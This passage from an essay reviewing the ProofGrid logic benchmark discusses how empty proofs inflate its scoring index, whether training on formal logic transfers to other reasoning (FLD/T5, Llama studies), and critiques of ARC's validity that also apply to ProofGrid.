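Returning empty proofs can also improve a model's index, because an empty proof has no steps to reject and so counts as consistent. On this task, o3 often returned empty proofs, and it has the third-best index despite solving only 22% of the problems. Long proofs put a model at a disadvantage, because each extra step is another chance of a contradiction. A fairer comparison would use only problems on which every model wrote a proof, and would report the share of rejected steps as well as the share of affected proofs.

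### Whether training on logic helps elsewhere

A more direct test is to train a model on formal proofs and see whether it improves at informal reasoning. It might improve if formal proof draws on a general ability.

In 2023, Morishita and colleagues trained versions of the small model T5 on English logic problems from their generator, FLD, and then tested them on other material. One test was EntailmentBank, a set of human-written explanations in which the model has to combine statements step by step to reach a conclusion. The trained models did better than T5 without the logic training, both on EntailmentBank and on other generated logic problems.

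This is real transfer, because EntailmentBank's sentences are meaningful while FLD's are deliberately meaningless. But in both tasks the model picks out relevant statements and writes down what follows from them, one step at a time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice at producing answers in that form, and a comparison with untrained T5 can't separate this from better logic. Morishita and colleagues also trained models on example sets that each emphasised a different aspect of deduction, such as longer proofs or more varied wording. They concluded that the training helps with many aspects but isn't enough alone for some of them.

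Xia and colleagues provide weaker evidence on this question, even though training greatly improved their Llama model's proofs. They proposed four tests of whether the model had learned to reason or had only memorized proofs. The model should still succeed when longer formulas replace the letters, find proofs deeper than those it trained on, handle problems with more letters, and find different proofs of the same statement. A model that passed all four would have learned something more general than a list of proofs. But the tests all use the same logic, so passing them wouldn't show that the model had become better at anything else.

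Neither study tested a current model. Leading models have already been trained on a huge amount of mathematics, code and argument, so further training on small logic problems might help them much less than it helped T5. A convincing experiment would train two copies of a strong model for the same length of time, one on formal proofs and one on other material, and compare them on tasks such as finding contradictions in a contract. Without the second copy, researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the logic or just from the additional training.

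### The standard that ARC fails

Arkoudas and Batzoglou themselves set out the right standard when they criticise the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet designed ARC to measure fluid intelligence, the same ability that Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed ProofGrid to measure.

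Critics object that nobody has shown that ARC scores correlate with fluid intelligence, and Chollet acknowledged this gap in his original paper. ARC looks like Raven's Progressive Matrices, an established intelligence test that uses visual patterns, but they argue that this resemblance isn't enough. Two tests can look alike but depend on different skills, such as visual search, working memory or familiarity with the format.

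The same objection applies to ProofGrid. The ProofGrid paper argues from the benchmark's construction that it should measure fluid reasoning, and contrasts it with other benchmarks. These arguments, like Chollet's, give reasons to expect a correlation with fluid reasoning, but they don't measure it. ProofGrid has no equivalent of the studies that compared Raven's matrices with other intelligence tests.

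Zhu cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure.

One of the more specific criticisms of ARC also applies in part to ProofGrid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite research by Wang and colleagues (2026) suggesting that about 80% of models' failures on ARC come from misperceiving the grids, before any reasoning starts. Notation can similarly get in the way of reasoning on ProofGrid. Its forgiving checker is a partial remedy, and a better one than ARC has, but it can't help a model that misunderstands a rule and builds its whole proof on the mistake.

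They also criticize ARC for covering too little of reasoning. They quote psychologists who divide fluid reasoning into deductive, quantitative and inductive parts and recommend that a test measure all three, or at least not lean heavily toward one. ARC covers only induction, the discovery of a rule from examples. ProofGrid is also narrow, since it covers only deduction. Even if its scores correlated well with other tests of deduction, it would leave out the reasoning a doctor uses to infer a likely cause from symptoms.
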